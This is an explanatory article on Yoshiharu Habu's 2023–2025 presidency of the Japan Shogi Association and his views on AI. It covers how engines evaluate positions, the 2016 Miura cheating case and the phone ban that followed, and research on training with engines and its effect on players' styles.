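# Yoshiharu Habu as president of the Japan Shogi Association, 2023 to 2025: his views on AI in shogi

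## Who is Habu, and what did he take on as president in 2023?

Yoshiharu Habu, born in 1970, is a Japanese professional shogi player who has won more major titles than anyone else. From 9 June 2023 to 6 June 2025 he was president of the Japan Shogi Association, the body that runs professional shogi. When he took office, the best programs had been stronger than any human for years. He had discussed them in public long before then, and many of his best-known remarks on AI come from outside his presidency.

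Shogi is the Japanese relative of chess. Two players try to checkmate each other's king on a board of 81 squares, but a player who captures a piece may later put it back on the board as their own. Because pieces never leave the game for good, shogi is far more complex than chess. The top professional championships are called the major titles, and there are now eight, up from seven in the 1990s.

The association traces its origin to 8 September 1924, when rival groups of Tokyo players united. It sets the calendar, trains apprentices and negotiates with the newspapers and broadcasters that sponsor tournaments and pay for written records of the moves. Every two years its voters, who are mostly players, elect a board of directors, and the directors choose a president from among themselves. Each full professional has one vote. The post has often gone to a famous player. Yasuharu Oyama, whose record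 of 80 major titles Habu passed in 2012, was president for twelve years, and Habu's teacher, Tatsuya Futakami, for fourteen.

Habu turned professional in December 1985, aged 15, and won his first major title at 19. On 14 February 1996 he became the first player to hold all seven major titles at once, and he held them all until 30 July. He has won 99 major titles in total. In December 2018 he lost the Ryuo title, which left him without a major title for the first time in 27 years, and in 2022 he fell out of the top class of the ranking leagues after 29 consecutive seasons. Late that year he won all six of his games in a challengers' league to earn a match for the Osho title against Sota Fujii, the leading player of the generation that grew up with shogi programs. They were level after four games, but Fujii won the next two and took the match in March 2023.

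### The presidency

Habu announced his candidacy the following month, citing the association's centenary in 2024 as his reason. He took office on 9 June 2023, succeeding Yasumitsu Sato, whom he had played since their primary-school tournaments. Sato had become president six years earlier, after Koji Tanigawa resigned over the association's handling of a cheating accusation in 2016.

From 2018, before he became president, Habu led the committee that studied what to do about the association's Tokyo headquarters, which dated from 1976. In June 2019 the members voted to move to a new site near Sendagaya station. As president, Habu presided over the unveiling of the new headquarters on 8 September 2024, the association's centenary, and it opened to the public on 1 October. The association also moved its Kansai office, which serves western Japan, from Osaka to the neighbouring city of Takatsuki.

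AI was a small part of this agenda. It was not part of the reason Habu gave for standing, and the most visible business of his two years was an anniversary, two buildings and, towards the end, the position of women in the profession. The association still had to deal with AI, as any governing body must when machines play its game better than people do.

On 1 April 2025 Habu announced that he would not stand again. Ichiyo Shimizu succeeded him on 6 June 2025, the first woman to lead the association. She had won 43 titles in the separate women's league, the second most in history, according to an editorial in The Japan News, *Japan Shogi Association* (2025).

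On the same day, the members also voted to give women a new way to become full professionals. Since 1974 the association has had two kinds of player, full professionals and women professionals. Women professionals have their own ranks and tournaments. Full professional status is open to both sexes, but no woman had ever attained it. Under the change, a woman who wins the Hakurei, the highest title in the women's game, five times may become a full professional. In April 2025, however, while Habu was still president, the association had introduced a rule that barred players from title matches between six weeks before childbirth and eight weeks after. It withdrew the rule in December, under Shimizu.

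The new route produced its first result in October 2026, more than a year after Habu left office. Akinai (2026), in *西山朋佳女流四冠がフリークラス棋士に*, reported that Tomoka Nishiyama had already tried the existing entrance examination, a series of games against professionals, and had lost it by three games to two in 2025. On 10 October 2026 she won her fifth Hakurei title, beating Kana Fukuma by four games to one. She had two weeks to decide whether to apply, and did so on 23 October. She told the press on the 26th and will become a full professional on 1 April 2027, at first outside the ranking leagues. Noboru Tamaru, a professional of the highest rank, has reservations. In *初の女性棋士・西山朋佳31歳決断の経緯と“3大問題点”*, he expects her schedule to be overcrowded if she also keeps playing women's events, and he rates her results in professional tournaments as about average.

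### How an engine scores a position

A shogi engine is a program that plays and analyses the game. Professionals study with engines, and broadcasters use them to show viewers who is ahead. In their slides *将棋AIの進化と最前線*, the engine developers Shiba and Noda divide an engine's work into search and evaluation.

Search corresponds to a human player's reading ahead. From the current position, the engine lists the legal moves, then the replies to each of them, and so on. If a player has on average N legal moves and a game lasts M moves, there are about N^M positions to examine. Shiba and Noda put this number at 10^220 for shogi and 10^120 for chess, so the engine cannot search to the end of the game. It stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number called the evaluation score. Usually, a positive score favours the player who moved first in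 the game, and a negative score favours the opponent.

In a small example from the slides, the first player has two possible moves. The opponent has three replies to the first move, leading to positions scored 7, 3 and 5, and three replies to the second, leading to positions scored 2, 4 and 1. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the first player, so the first move is worth 3 and the second is worth 1. The first player should choose the first move, which gives the whole position a score of 3. Once the engine has scored the first move at 3 and found a reply to the second that scores 2, it can skip the remaining replies, because the second move cannot be worth more than 2.

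A shogi program's strength now depends on the quality of its evaluation function. Until the early 2000s programmers wrote this function by hand, which required them to know shogi well. They then began to have the computer derive it from large numbers of positions. An article that the Government of Japan published in 2018 illustrates the change with a pattern that is not part of ordinary shogi teaching. The program treats pieces as points of a geometric figure, and three that form a right-angled isosceles triangle might be worth ten points. In current engines the evaluation function is a neural network. Some engines use a small, fast network that runs on an ordinary processor, so they can search many positions. Others use a much larger network on graphics chips, which evaluates each position more accurately but slows the search.

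The large networks give a probability of winning directly. For an engine that gives a score, a conversion is necessary, and programmers commonly use the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v/600))

Here v is the evaluation score and p is the estimated probability that the first player wins. For a score of 600, v/600 is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and p is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A score of 0 gives 50%, 300 gives 62%, and 1,200 gives 88%, so each extra point raises the probability less as the lead grows. The constant 600 is a convention that varies between engines. With a constant of 750, a score of 600 would give 69%. Developers also convert probabilities into scores. Shiba and Noda describe how they take winning probabilities from a large network, turn them into scores and train a small network on the result.

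A figure of 73% on a television screen is therefore an engine's estimate converted by a formula. It does not factor in who is playing, how tired they are, or whether a human could find the moves the estimate depends on.

### People against engines, 2005 to 2017

Work on computer shogi began in 1974, and for two decades the programs were weak. By 2005 they had reached the level of a strong amateur. That year an engine named TACOS gave the professional Takanori Hashimoto a hard game without a handicap, and the association responded by forbidding professionals to play computers in public. It allowed exceptions, and in 2007 Akira Watanabe, then the Ryuo titleholder, played the engine Bonanza without a handicap and won, though not easily.

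The next step came from computer scientists. In *情報処理学会が日本将棋連盟に「コンピュータ将棋」で挑戦状*, Matsubara and Shiratori (2010) and other members of the Information Processing Society of Japan describe how the society was looking for a way to mark its fiftieth anniversary. One member, Hideyuki Nakashima, recalled that the idea arose over drinks and that they had Habu in mind as the opponent. The shogi association's president agreed in principle. Then the financial crisis arrived and sponsors stayed away. Meanwhile the engines kept improving, and Nakashima began to worry that they would be too strong by the time anyone could play them.

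On 2 April 2010 the society delivered a formal challenge. The association accepted and named Shimizu, the future president, as its first player. When a reporter asked her what distinguished a human from a computer, she said it was enthusiasm that comes from the heart. The challengers planned to have several engines vote on each move. If they won, they would next face a male professional. The association expected that the Meijin, the holder of the oldest title, would not have to play for about five years. Shimizu lost the match that October.

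In 2017 the engine Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, the reigning Meijin. It was the first time an engine had defeated a Meijin. There is no record of an official match between Habu and an engine, although the series had started from the idea of arranging one.

### Habu on AI before he took office

Habu set out his views at length in a discussion with a cognitive scientist and an industrialist on 7 July 2017, weeks after Sato's defeat and almost six years before Habu became president. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, published the discussion that October as *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係*. Habu said engines had become so strong that even professionals could rarely beat them, largely because programmers shared their code openly and improved on one another's work. He showed little alarm at this and was more interested in the effect on human players. Skill in shogi depends on seeing at a glance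 whether a position has a good shape, and he thought that exposure to engines' moves was widening the range of shapes that players could accept as beautiful. Engines had also revived openings from fifty or a hundred years earlier that professionals had written off. When the industrialist asked whether players understood the new moves they were adopting, Habu replied that they probably did not in any deep sense.

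This led to his main reservation, that deep learning, the method behind large neural networks, gives impressive results without showing how it reached them. He argued that new technology needs a mechanism or a person that can explain it to its users. He also found engines' play incoherent to a human eye, because they choose the best move afresh each turn and follow no visible plan, and he expected the unease this caused to last.

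His argument about creativity was more specific and more open to dispute. He said that original ideas tend to look bad at first. An engine might score one at minus 300 or minus 500 (38% and 30% by the formula above) and discard it, whereas in real games a line can stay negative for ten or twenty moves before it turns favourable. He concluded that AI could not have this kind of creativity. But an engine rejects such a move only when its search doesn't reach the eventual gain or its evaluation function misses it, and both were improving fast. In the same discussion, Habu mentioned that the newest engine was said to beat the previous year's nine times out of ten. He was less categorical about science, where he thought AI trained on past Nobel-winning work might produce research of that class. But he thought it would never produce something like Funassyi, a homemade pear mascot popular in Japan,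 whose appeal is that nobody is sure it means anything.

He was relaxed about AI's effect on society. He compared it to automatic ticket gates, which passengers resisted at first and soon stopped noticing, and he hoped it would allow teaching to be tailored to each pupil. At the time he was speaking as a player and had no responsibility for the rules other players followed.

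## How does professional shogi keep AI out of the playing room, and where did Habu stand?

Professional shogi keeps AI out of the playing room mainly by banning phones. The association announced the ban in October 2016, almost seven years before Habu became president. That same month, it became involved in a cheating accusation that led to its president's departure. Habu commented on that case as a player. He inherited the ban as president, but there appears to be no published statement by him about it from his time in office.

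### Why a phone became a threat

Consulting an engine during a game would not have helped professionals while engines were weaker than they were, but by 2016 an engine's advice was better than a player's own judgement. Professionals had played engines in public every year since 2012, and The Japan Times (2016) put the tally at five wins for the humans, twelve for the engines and one draw. One of the engines' wins was against Hiroyuki Miura in 2013. A player's phone didn't have to be powerful, because it could connect to an engine on another computer.

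A cheat also wouldn't need much help. Professionals find good moves most of the time without assistance, and one or two difficult positions decide many games. Suppose a player can choose between a natural move that leaves the evaluation score at 0 and a hard-to-find one that raises it to 1,200. By the conversion formula given earlier, the second move raises the estimated chance of winning from 50% to 88%. The player might not even have to see the move on the screen. A strong professional could tell from a high score alone that there was a good move to look for, and could then find it at the board.

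The association had no specific rule about leaving one's seat during a game and relied on players' honour. Games can last all day and players rest in other rooms, so a player could not tell whether an absent opponent was lying down or looking at a screen.

### The accusation against Miura

Miura was 42 and held the ninth dan, the highest rank. In early September 2016 he beat Tadahisa Maruyama two games to one for the right to challenge Akira Watanabe in the 29th Ryuo match. The Ryuo carries the largest prize in shogi, and in recent years the winner has received 44 million yen and the loser 16.5 million. The first game was scheduled for 15 October.

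Over the preceding months, opponents had come to think Miura was leaving his seat unusually often. More players were also asking for stricter rules, and on 5 October the association announced that it would ban smartphones from playing areas. Five days later Watanabe and six other leading players met in private to discuss the suspicions, without inviting Miura. An association source told The Japan Times that the group included Koji Tanigawa, the president, Akira Shima, one of the association's executives, and Shota Chida, a young professional known for his knowledge of engines. They looked at data in which Miura's moves regularly matched an engine's recommendations. According to the same source, Watanabe said he would not play an opponent suspected of cheating, although he knew that refusing could cost him the title.

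Officials questioned Miura the next day with Watanabe in the room. Miura denied cheating and said he had left his seat to rest. He also offered to miss the match, saying he could not play while people doubted him. On 12 October the association suspended him until the end of the year and gave his place to Maruyama, who lost to Watanabe four games to three.

The association's official reason for suspending Miura was that he had said he would withdraw but had not submitted the formal notice by the deadline. This allowed it to punish him without establishing that he had cheated, for which it had only circumstantial evidence. Miura said through a lawyer that he had offered officials images showing all the software on his computer and phone, and that they had penalised him without examining them.

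Habu commented that same month, more than six years before his presidency, in a short message on his wife's Twitter account. He confirmed that he had described the case as close to grey. He added that it would be hard to prove either innocence or guilt, and that the principle should be not to punish anyone on suspicion. He did not express confidence in Miura, but the principle he stated was hard to reconcile with what the association had just done.

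### The panel's findings and the resignations

At the end of October the association appointed an outside panel, which reported on 26 December. The panel found no evidence that Miura had used software. It also rejected the claim that had started the affair, that he had been away from his seat excessively. But the panel thought the association had had no real alternative to acting as it did, with the match days away.

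Those two findings are in tension. Miura asked why the association had barred him from a title match if there was no evidence of wrongdoing, and the panel answered, in effect, that the timetable forced the decision. That may fairly describe the pressure on the officials, but Miura, who had done nothing wrong, bore all the harm and could not get the match back.

Tanigawa apologised the day after the report. He said Miura could return to official games in January and that he and other executives would take a pay cut of around 30% for three months, as The Japan Times (2016) reported. Tanigawa resigned on 18 January 2017, and The Japan Times (2017) quoted his admission of "a flaw" in the handling of the suspicion. Shima, who had been in charge of the association's response, left the board with him. Sato took over as president in early February.

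Twenty-eight current and former professionals petitioned for the removal of five other directors, and the association's members voted on the matter on 27 February. Of the 234 people entitled to vote, 216 did so, and a majority dismissed three of the five.

Sato and Miura announced a settlement on 24 May 2017. The association agreed to pay Miura an undisclosed sum for lost game fees, mental anguish and damage to his reputation. Both sides accepted the panel's report. Miura had met Watanabe beforehand and accepted an apology from him too. Miura has stayed among the stronger players, and in the 2025–26 season he and Habu were both in the top class of the Ryuo tournament.

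### Why agreement rates could not prove cheating

The data at the private meeting concerned what shogi players call the agreement rate, the share of a player's moves that match an engine's first choice. A high rate doesn't prove cheating, because honest players also match engines often. Some moves are forced, such as the only escape from a check. Others come from openings that both players know by heart, and by 2016 many professionals were training with the same software that Miura's rivals suspected him of using. The rate also depends on the engine and how long it runs, since an engine may change its first choice as it searches deeper, so an investigator who tries several settings is more likely to find a high rate.

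A player could cheat and leave almost no trace. Suppose 36 of a player's 60 moves in a game match the engine's, a rate of 60%. If the player had looked up two of the others at critical moments, 38 would match, or 63%. Those two moves could decide the game, but the increase is well within the normal variation between honest games.

Scale makes this worse, as some invented figures show. Suppose professionals play 2,500 honest games a year and a test based on agreement rates wrongly flags 5% of them. The test then produces 125 false alarms a year. Now add five games in which someone really did cheat, and assume generously that the test catches four. The share of flagged games that involved cheating is

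4 / (4 + 125) ≈ 3%

so about 97 of every 100 flagged games would be honest. A stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of honest games would still give 25 false alarms, and it would probably miss more of the real cases.

Even a pattern of suspicious games can arise by chance when there are enough players. With the same 5% error rate, an honest player with 40 games a year has an 87% chance of at least one flagged game and about a 14% chance of four or more. Among 150 such players, roughly 20 would have four or more flagged games in a single year. If colleagues already suspect one of those 20 because of his habits at the board, the flagged games will seem to confirm their suspicion.

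Agreement rates can still help officials decide whom to watch more closely. To support a penalty, though, officials would also need other evidence, such as a phone record or a witness, and the investigators in Miura's case had none.

### The rules on devices

It therefore makes more sense to control devices than to judge moves. An official can check whether a phone is in the room without relying on anyone's opinion of how a human ought to play. Controlling devices also protects players who are accused. Under the honour system, Miura could only deny the charge and offer his devices for inspection afterwards, whereas a player whose phone was locked away throughout the game has a much stronger defence.

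On 5 October 2016, the association announced rules that barred players from bringing smartphones into playing areas and from leaving the Shogi Kaikan, its headquarters, during their games. The BBC's *Japan shogi players face smartphone ban*, citing the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, added that players would have to keep their phones in lockers so that they could not reach them during breaks. The ban also covered other electronic devices and was to take effect that December.

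The two parts depend on each other. A locker is of little use if a player can walk to a café and borrow a phone, or meet a friend who has been following the game with an engine. Even together, they do not rule out a hidden device or a helper inside the building, and they rely on somebody checking.

The association announced the ban a week before it suspended Miura, so it was responding to players' general unease rather than to his case. But he played the games that aroused suspicion before the ban took effect, which is why no one could confirm or dispel the suspicion at the time.

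Press accounts of the announcement describe the restrictions but give no scale of penalties. A dispute over a different rule gives some idea of how severe the association can be. It ruled that a professional had forfeited three games by playing with his nose outside his face mask, in breach of a temporary match rule, and then suspended him for three months. He sued for 3.79 million yen, arguing that the association had misread its own rule. On 18 October 2024, a Tokyo court rejected his claims for money and declined to rule on his standing in the ranking leagues. The penalties predate Habu's presidency, but the judgment came during it. The case did not involve engines, but it illustrates the practical advantage of a rule about conduct. Anyone in the room could see where the mask was, which made a breach easier to establish than in Miura's case, where the question was the source of a player's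 ideas.

### The cost to players

The obvious objection to the ban is that it treats every professional as a suspect. Players who have never cheated must hand over their phones and stay indoors, possibly for a whole day, out of reach of their families, because a few colleagues might cheat. An honour system also has some value in itself in a small profession where people play one another for decades, and the association admits that this system has failed when it makes players lock up their phones.

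The association's justification was that the players themselves were asking for a change, which is reasonable, and the events of the following week strengthened it. By October 2016, players no longer trusted one another under the honour system. Watanabe was prepared to risk his title rather than play Miura, and a group of leading players was examining a colleague's moves without his knowledge. A day without a phone is a small imposition compared with that. The argument is weaker for the ban on leaving the building, which restricts players' movements as well as their equipment, although without it they could easily get around the locker rule.

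### Habu's record as president

Habu had played under these rules for more than six years when he took office, including at the highest level of competition. In 2017, the first full year of the ban, he took the Ryuo title from Watanabe by four games to one.

There is no sign that the association changed its device rules between June 2023 and June 2025, or that Habu proposed changing them. There also appears to be no published statement by him from those two years about phones, cheating or the Miura case. If he did discuss them, the most likely occasion was his speech at the Japan National Press Club in Tokyo on 1 December 2023, six months into his term. *Japan Shogi Association chairman Yoshiharu Habu speaks* (Tsunoda, 2023), a captioned press photograph, gives the date and place of the speech but not its content.

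Habu's clearest known position on fairness is still the one he took in October 2016, that suspicion alone does not justify punishment. The rules he inherited fit that principle because they let officials check something other than the quality of a player's moves. But he did not write them, and saying he kept them for that reason would be a guess.

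## What has Habu said about young players who train with AI?

The ban on devices applies only during games. Between games, professionals may use engines as much as they like, and nearly all of them do. Habu appears to have published no statement about this kind of training during his two years as president. The first of his two main statements came in January 2022, seventeen months before he took office, when he described Sota Fujii as part of the first generation that grew up with AI. In the second, in April 2026, ten months after he left, he warned that players who let an engine do their thinking lose their way when a game departs from their preparation.

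### How a professional studies with an engine

A player starts with a position to study, perhaps from a recent loss or from an opening that the next opponent favours. Shiba and Noda describe how the player enters it into the program, which returns a recommended move and an evaluation score.

The player then compares candidate moves. Suppose the engine gives its first choice 120 points and the player's own idea 60. By the conversion formula given earlier, these scores mean winning chances of 55% and 52.5%, so the engine's choice offers little advantage if the player understands the other move better. The score also doesn't reflect whether a human could find the follow-up moves. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) describes the same problem in chess. The player therefore tries the replies a human opponent would likely choose and watches where the score jumps. A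 jump means one side has made a mistake, but the player still has to work out why.

Players then memorise the promising lines to save time on the clock and avoid known traps, but no one can learn them all. If an opponent has three reasonable replies at each of five turns, there are 3^5 = 243 lines. A player who prepares for one reply per turn, and guesses it correctly 80% of the time, has only an 11% chance (0.8^10) of still being in a prepared line after ten replies. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why preparation usually runs out early. After that, players have to think for themselves, and they can test whether they are able to by practising against other people.

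Masayuki Toyoshima, who took the Kisei title from Habu in 2018, once dropped that last step. In *A Talk Between Masayuki Toyoshima and Keiji Shibai*, a Kansai University interview from March 2021, he recalled feeling in his early twenties that he had stopped improving. Hardly any other professionals were studying with software, so he stopped studying with people for a while and worked only with engines. This didn't help at first, but then he began to come out of the opening ahead of his opponents, and he rose to the top of the unofficial ratings. By 2021 other players were doing the same, and he had lost his advantage in the opening.

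Toyoshima had joined the association's apprentice school at nine and turned professional at 16, so he already had years of human training when he made the switch. He said nobody has a method for deciding how strong a player should be before starting to study with software. That is probably the most important question for apprentices and their teachers, and it can't be answered from his success.

In January 2025, while Habu was president, Fujii's teacher, Masataka Sugimoto, said in Mitsubishi Electric's *Choose better, not best* (2025) that young players use AI skilfully but that human experience and intuition get too little attention. He is sometimes baffled when players dismiss moves he has always believed in. He thinks teachers should now concentrate on what to do with the knowledge AI provides, since only a human can teach that. He also said that many professionals play the move they believe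 in, "better" rather than "best", instead of the engine's first choice, and admitted that this might just be professional pride. There is also a practical case for doing so, as in the example above, where the player gives up 2.5 percentage points for a position he knows how to handle.

### Fujii's record and the 2022 conversation

Fujii was born in July 2002 and turned professional on 1 October 2016 at the age of 14 years and two months, the youngest player ever to do so. By the following June he had won a record 29 games in a row, and he took his first major title in July 2020, according to Aichi Prefecture's profile. On 11 October 2023, four months into Habu's presidency, he won the Oza title and became the first player to hold all eight major titles, Jiji Press reported in *藤井八冠に総理大臣顕彰 政府、11月中旬に表彰式* (2023).

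Sota Fujii no longer holds all eight titles, but he still dominates the game. In his first ten years as a professional, up to 1 October 2026, he lost only 100 of 562 official games, a winning rate of 82%, according to the cartoonist Junsei Chida (2026) in *藤井聡太24歳、プロ10年562局で「100敗しかしてない」*. Chida also reported, in *藤井聡太竜王が圧巻6連覇のウラで*, that Fujii held six titles in November 2026 and kept the Ryuo title for a sixth year running on the 21st by beating Shinichiro Hattori 4–0.

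Habu and Fujii spoke on 4 January 2022, and Keidanren published the conversation that April. Habu called Fujii, who was then 19 and held four titles, a "digital native" who had always treated AI as something ordinary. He said that most people use AI to make life easier, whereas shogi players use it to improve their skill, and he expected the path Fujii was opening to be a great asset to the next generation. But he said he did not know in detail how Fujii used AI.

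Habu was much more specific about a skill that does not come from training with engines. Shogi players have long trained on checkmate problems, composed positions in which the solver must find a forced mate. By 2019 Fujii had won the annual solving championship five times in a row. Habu was amazed that in real games Fujii could see a mate more than ten moves long, or tell at once that there was none. He attributed this to pattern recognition developed by solving many problems. Fujii was more cautious, saying that the solutions seldom apply directly in a game, but that spending up to several hours on one problem had helped him think for a long time about difficult positions.

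Habu did not say how much of Fujii's strength comes from AI. Access to engines cannot explain Fujii's strength, because his rivals have the same programs. He may use them better than they do, but he was also an exceptional solver before he turned professional, and we cannot tell from his results alone how much each contributed. He also does not play like a machine. In *「控室から悲鳴が！」“AI級の藤井聡太”ですら…なぜ“19手詰め”を見落とすのか* (2026), Tamaru discusses a game in which Fujii spent all his remaining time on a move and still missed a forced mate of 19 moves.

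### Habu's essay of April 2026

Habu's fullest statement on training with AI is *AIと未知* ("AI and the unknown"), which he dictated to an interviewer, Chiemi Tsukada, as the opening message for a magazine's April 2026 issue. By then he was still a player but no longer the association's president.

Habu says almost every professional now uses AI in some form. He has noticed that even experienced professionals have become prone to mistakes when an opponent plays a move they did not examine with the engine. Before AI, players had reasoned their way to the position and could go on reasoning from there, like climbers going up a mountain one step at a time. Players who have left the reasoning to AI are like people who get out of a helicopter at about 1,000 metres and have to climb from there without knowing where they are or which way to go. He therefore advises players to learn not only the move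 but also why it is good and how the line leads up to it.

Habu denies that AI in itself weakens human thinking. He says people who bring their own questions to it and keep up the exchange may progress rapidly without a teacher, and could quite possibly learn in six months what used to take five years. Most people currently use AI to avoid tedious or difficult work, but he thinks it is a waste to use it only for that when it could also develop human talent.

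He is less certain about how to go about it. He says he is still experimenting, and that age and experience do not matter because everyone is starting from the same place. He says people should try things with AI and learn from the ones that turn out to be mistakes. However far AI advances, he expects people will always face situations that existing knowledge cannot get them through. To prepare, he suggests deliberately practicing without guidance. Players might tackle unknown positions without AI, argue over them with other people and get things wrong, or go somewhere they have never been.

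That last suggestion seems to conflict with an earlier view. Habu argued at some point between 1990 and 2012 that shogi is purely a board game and that life experience does not help a player at all, according to *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (Yamamura and Hayashi, 2022).

### Do the warning and the promise hold up?

The closest test of the warning is an experiment with chess players by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. They recruited 216 chess-club members who had trained for at least a year, about half of them aged 18 or younger, as Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. The researchers randomly assigned the members to two groups, and for 12 weeks both groups played against an engine set to their level, alongside their usual coaching. Both groups received alerts when a good move was available, but not the move itself, and feedback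 after they had moved. One group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. According to Poulidis's page on the experiment, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the button also gave the idea behind the move and a likely continuation.

Students without the AI-assistance button improved by 64%, while those with it improved by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that students used the button sparingly at first, but by the end pressed it every three or four moves. They told the researchers they knew it was bad for their learning. Strong players overused it too. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers retested everyone weeks later.

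This supports Habu's view that players need to do the reasoning themselves, but it casts some doubt on his promise of faster learning. The students with the button could ask whenever they wanted and received an explanation along with the move, yet they learned less than half as much. Having questions for an AI does not seem to be enough if the learner asks before trying to find the answer. The results may not apply to professionals, who have far more skill and much stronger reasons to prepare well. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether engines speed up learning compared with coaching alone.

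In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 users of an online chess platform. Users were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after a success than after a failure. However, feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. This fits Habu's advice to learn from mistakes.

There is less evidence for his claim that professionals now go wrong as soon as their preparation ends. The closest is a study of Go, the game in which players surround territory with stones. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fate of each group of stones depended on the others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, players have kept more of the board unsettled at once,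 as engines do, although the trend began around 2008. In even positions, players' error rate climbs steadily through the late middlegame, while the engines' error rate seems to stay low. Professionals have evidently learned to enter more complex positions without handling them as well as engines do. But such positions would cause mistakes however a player had prepared. A proper test of Habu's claim would compare how well professionals played the first few moves after their preparation ended, before and after engines arrived, in positions of similar difficulty. No one appears to have done this for shogi.

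The evidence doesn't support a tenfold gain in learning speed either. Yamamura and Hayashi quote Akira Watanabe as saying that a standard line used to take about ten years to establish and now takes a day, but that describes how fast the profession settles a question, not how fast a person learns. The careers of the two best-known prodigies show a much smaller difference. Habu turned professional at 15 and won his first major title at 19, long before engines were useful. Fujii reached the same milestones at 14 and 17. Ages are a crude measure, since the apprentice system promotes only about four players a year regardless of ability, but these ages are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain.

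Evidence from professional shogi complicates Habu's remark about a common starting line. Yamamura and Hayashi analysed professional games from 1968 to 2019, using the age at which players turned professional as a rough measure of talent. In the final period, which began in 2013, talent made less difference among players of the same age, but winning rates fell faster as players got older. A player's winning rate dropped by about two percentage points with each extra year of age. The steeper decline appeared only among those who had turned professional by the age of 20, a group that includes Habu.

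The study attributes these changes to AI, but it compares periods, so anything else that changed after 2012 could have contributed. It also says that players used engines widely only from 2017, so much of its "AI period" came before engines were in wide use. Older players can still win titles. In autumn 2026, Akihito Hirose, at 39, unexpectedly took the Oza from Takumi Ito, a player in his twenties, as Tamaru describes in *「下馬評は良くなかった」伊藤匠から王座奪取の広瀬章人39歳*.

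### Are players becoming more alike?

Players who learn from the same programs may end up playing the same way. In a survey of chess experts in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style. The evidence from Go is more mixed. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,000 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. Opening moves were least varied in 2012, before superhuman AI existed, and became moderately more varied when it arrived. The openings in use changed sharply in 2018, then returned to their earlier pace of change, and no new families of openings appeared. However, Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves, so players could be converging later in the game.

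For shogi, the best evidence is *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, by Noboru Kosaku, a researcher and strong amateur player. He counted the openings in official games from April 2011 to March 2022, using the association's database, and compared them with the openings that engines played at their annual world championship. Until about 2014, engines had little effect, because most of them had learned from human games and played human openings. From 2015, professionals began to adopt the engines' openings.

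| Season (from April) | Official games | Side pawn capture | Yagura | Ranging rook | Ranging rook share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,379 | 284 | 212 | 1,233 | 52% |
| 2015 | 2,577 | 420 | 346 | 1,089 | 42% |
| 2018 | 2,728 | 169 | 127 | 1,221 | 45% |
| 2021 | 2,721 | 94 | 408 | 1,093 | 40% |

Side pawn capture, a sharp opening, almost disappeared as engines came to rate it poorly for one side. Yagura, in which both players traditionally built a solid castle around the king, became much less common, then recovered in a different form, with the second player often attacking before finishing the castle. Engines also revived gangi, an old formation. Professionals used it in 23 games in the 2016 season and 120 in the next, mostly after a version of the engine Ponanza won with it at the May 2017 championship.

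The exception is the ranging rook, a family of openings in which a player moves the rook from its starting place on the right to the centre or left. Several strong engines deduct 100 to 200 points for this alone, which lowers the estimated chance of winning from 50% to between 42% and 46%. The top engines now rarely play it, but professionals still do. Its share of games fell over the decade, but mostly by 2015, when engines had only begun to influence players' choices.

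Kosaku's explanation is that ranging rook games last longer. Fujii, who keeps his rook at home, averaged about 105 moves a game in the 2021 season against opponents who did the same, and about 120 against ranging rook players over the three seasons to March 2022. Humans rarely get through a game without a mistake, so a small deficit in the opening matters less when many moves remain in which to recover. Sugimoto, a ranging rook specialist, is presumably one of those who choose "better" over "best". But a longer game also gives the player who started behind more chances to go wrong. To benefit, the ranging rook player would need to handle the resulting positions better than the opponent, and Kosaku gives no winning rates to show whether this happens.

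## What future did Habu see for a game that machines play better?

Habu's known statements as president about the future of shogi concern fans, sponsors and towns, and do not mention AI. Most date from late 2024, the association's centenary year. His Press Club speech of December 2023 has no known passage on the subject. His remarks on AI and the game's future date from before he took office in June 2023 or after he left in June 2025. The most serious threat to the game, engines that nearly always win when they move first, became clear only in 2026.

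### What he said in office

At the association's centenary ceremony in 2024, Habu said that the spread of print culture, especially newspapers, had helped it grow. A Yomiuri newspaper executive quoted the speech on 4 October 2024, at a party on the eve of the Ryuo match, according to Gakusei Shinbun's *The 37th Ryuo Championship Best of Seven* (2024). About half of the association's income comes from the fees that newspapers and other sponsors pay for tournaments, as a Tokyo High Court judgment noted after Habu had left office. In return, sponsors get exclusive use of the game records. Engines can produce stronger games at almost no cost, so the sponsors are evidently paying for games between particular people.

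Habu, who also spoke at the party, praised the poster's slogan about the courage to challenge the Ryuo, a play on the name of the challenger, Yuki Sasaki. He expected the match to produce many new moves because Sasaki and Fujii were both experts in the bishop exchange, an opening in which the players trade bishops early. He did not mention engines. Sasaki came closer to explaining what a human opponent offers when he said Fujii had a strength that could be understood only by playing him, not from the game record.

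Habu's longest known statement is a conversation with Takeshi Hamada, the mayor of Takatsuki. They spoke in December 2024, the month the association's new western headquarters opened there, and the city's magazine, *Takatsuki DAYS*, published the conversation in April 2025. Habu said the building projects had made him realise how many people wanted to support shogi. When the news reported the plans, fans sent the association their own analyses without being asked. He wanted fans to visit Takatsuki as if on a pilgrimage, and promised the association would promote the idea. He thought shogi could help enliven a town, and hoped Takatsuki would become a model for others. The city already gives every first-year primary school pupil a set of shogi pieces.

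He also described the demands of a title match. He said that putting on a kimono focuses the mind but trying too hard can backfire, and that the games are so long that concentration and stamina count as well as skill. When he has thought about a position until he is confused, he often does better by going back to his first intuition. The mayor did not ask him about AI, and Habu did not compare players with engines, but engines have none of these difficulties, which are part of what makes a match between people worth following.

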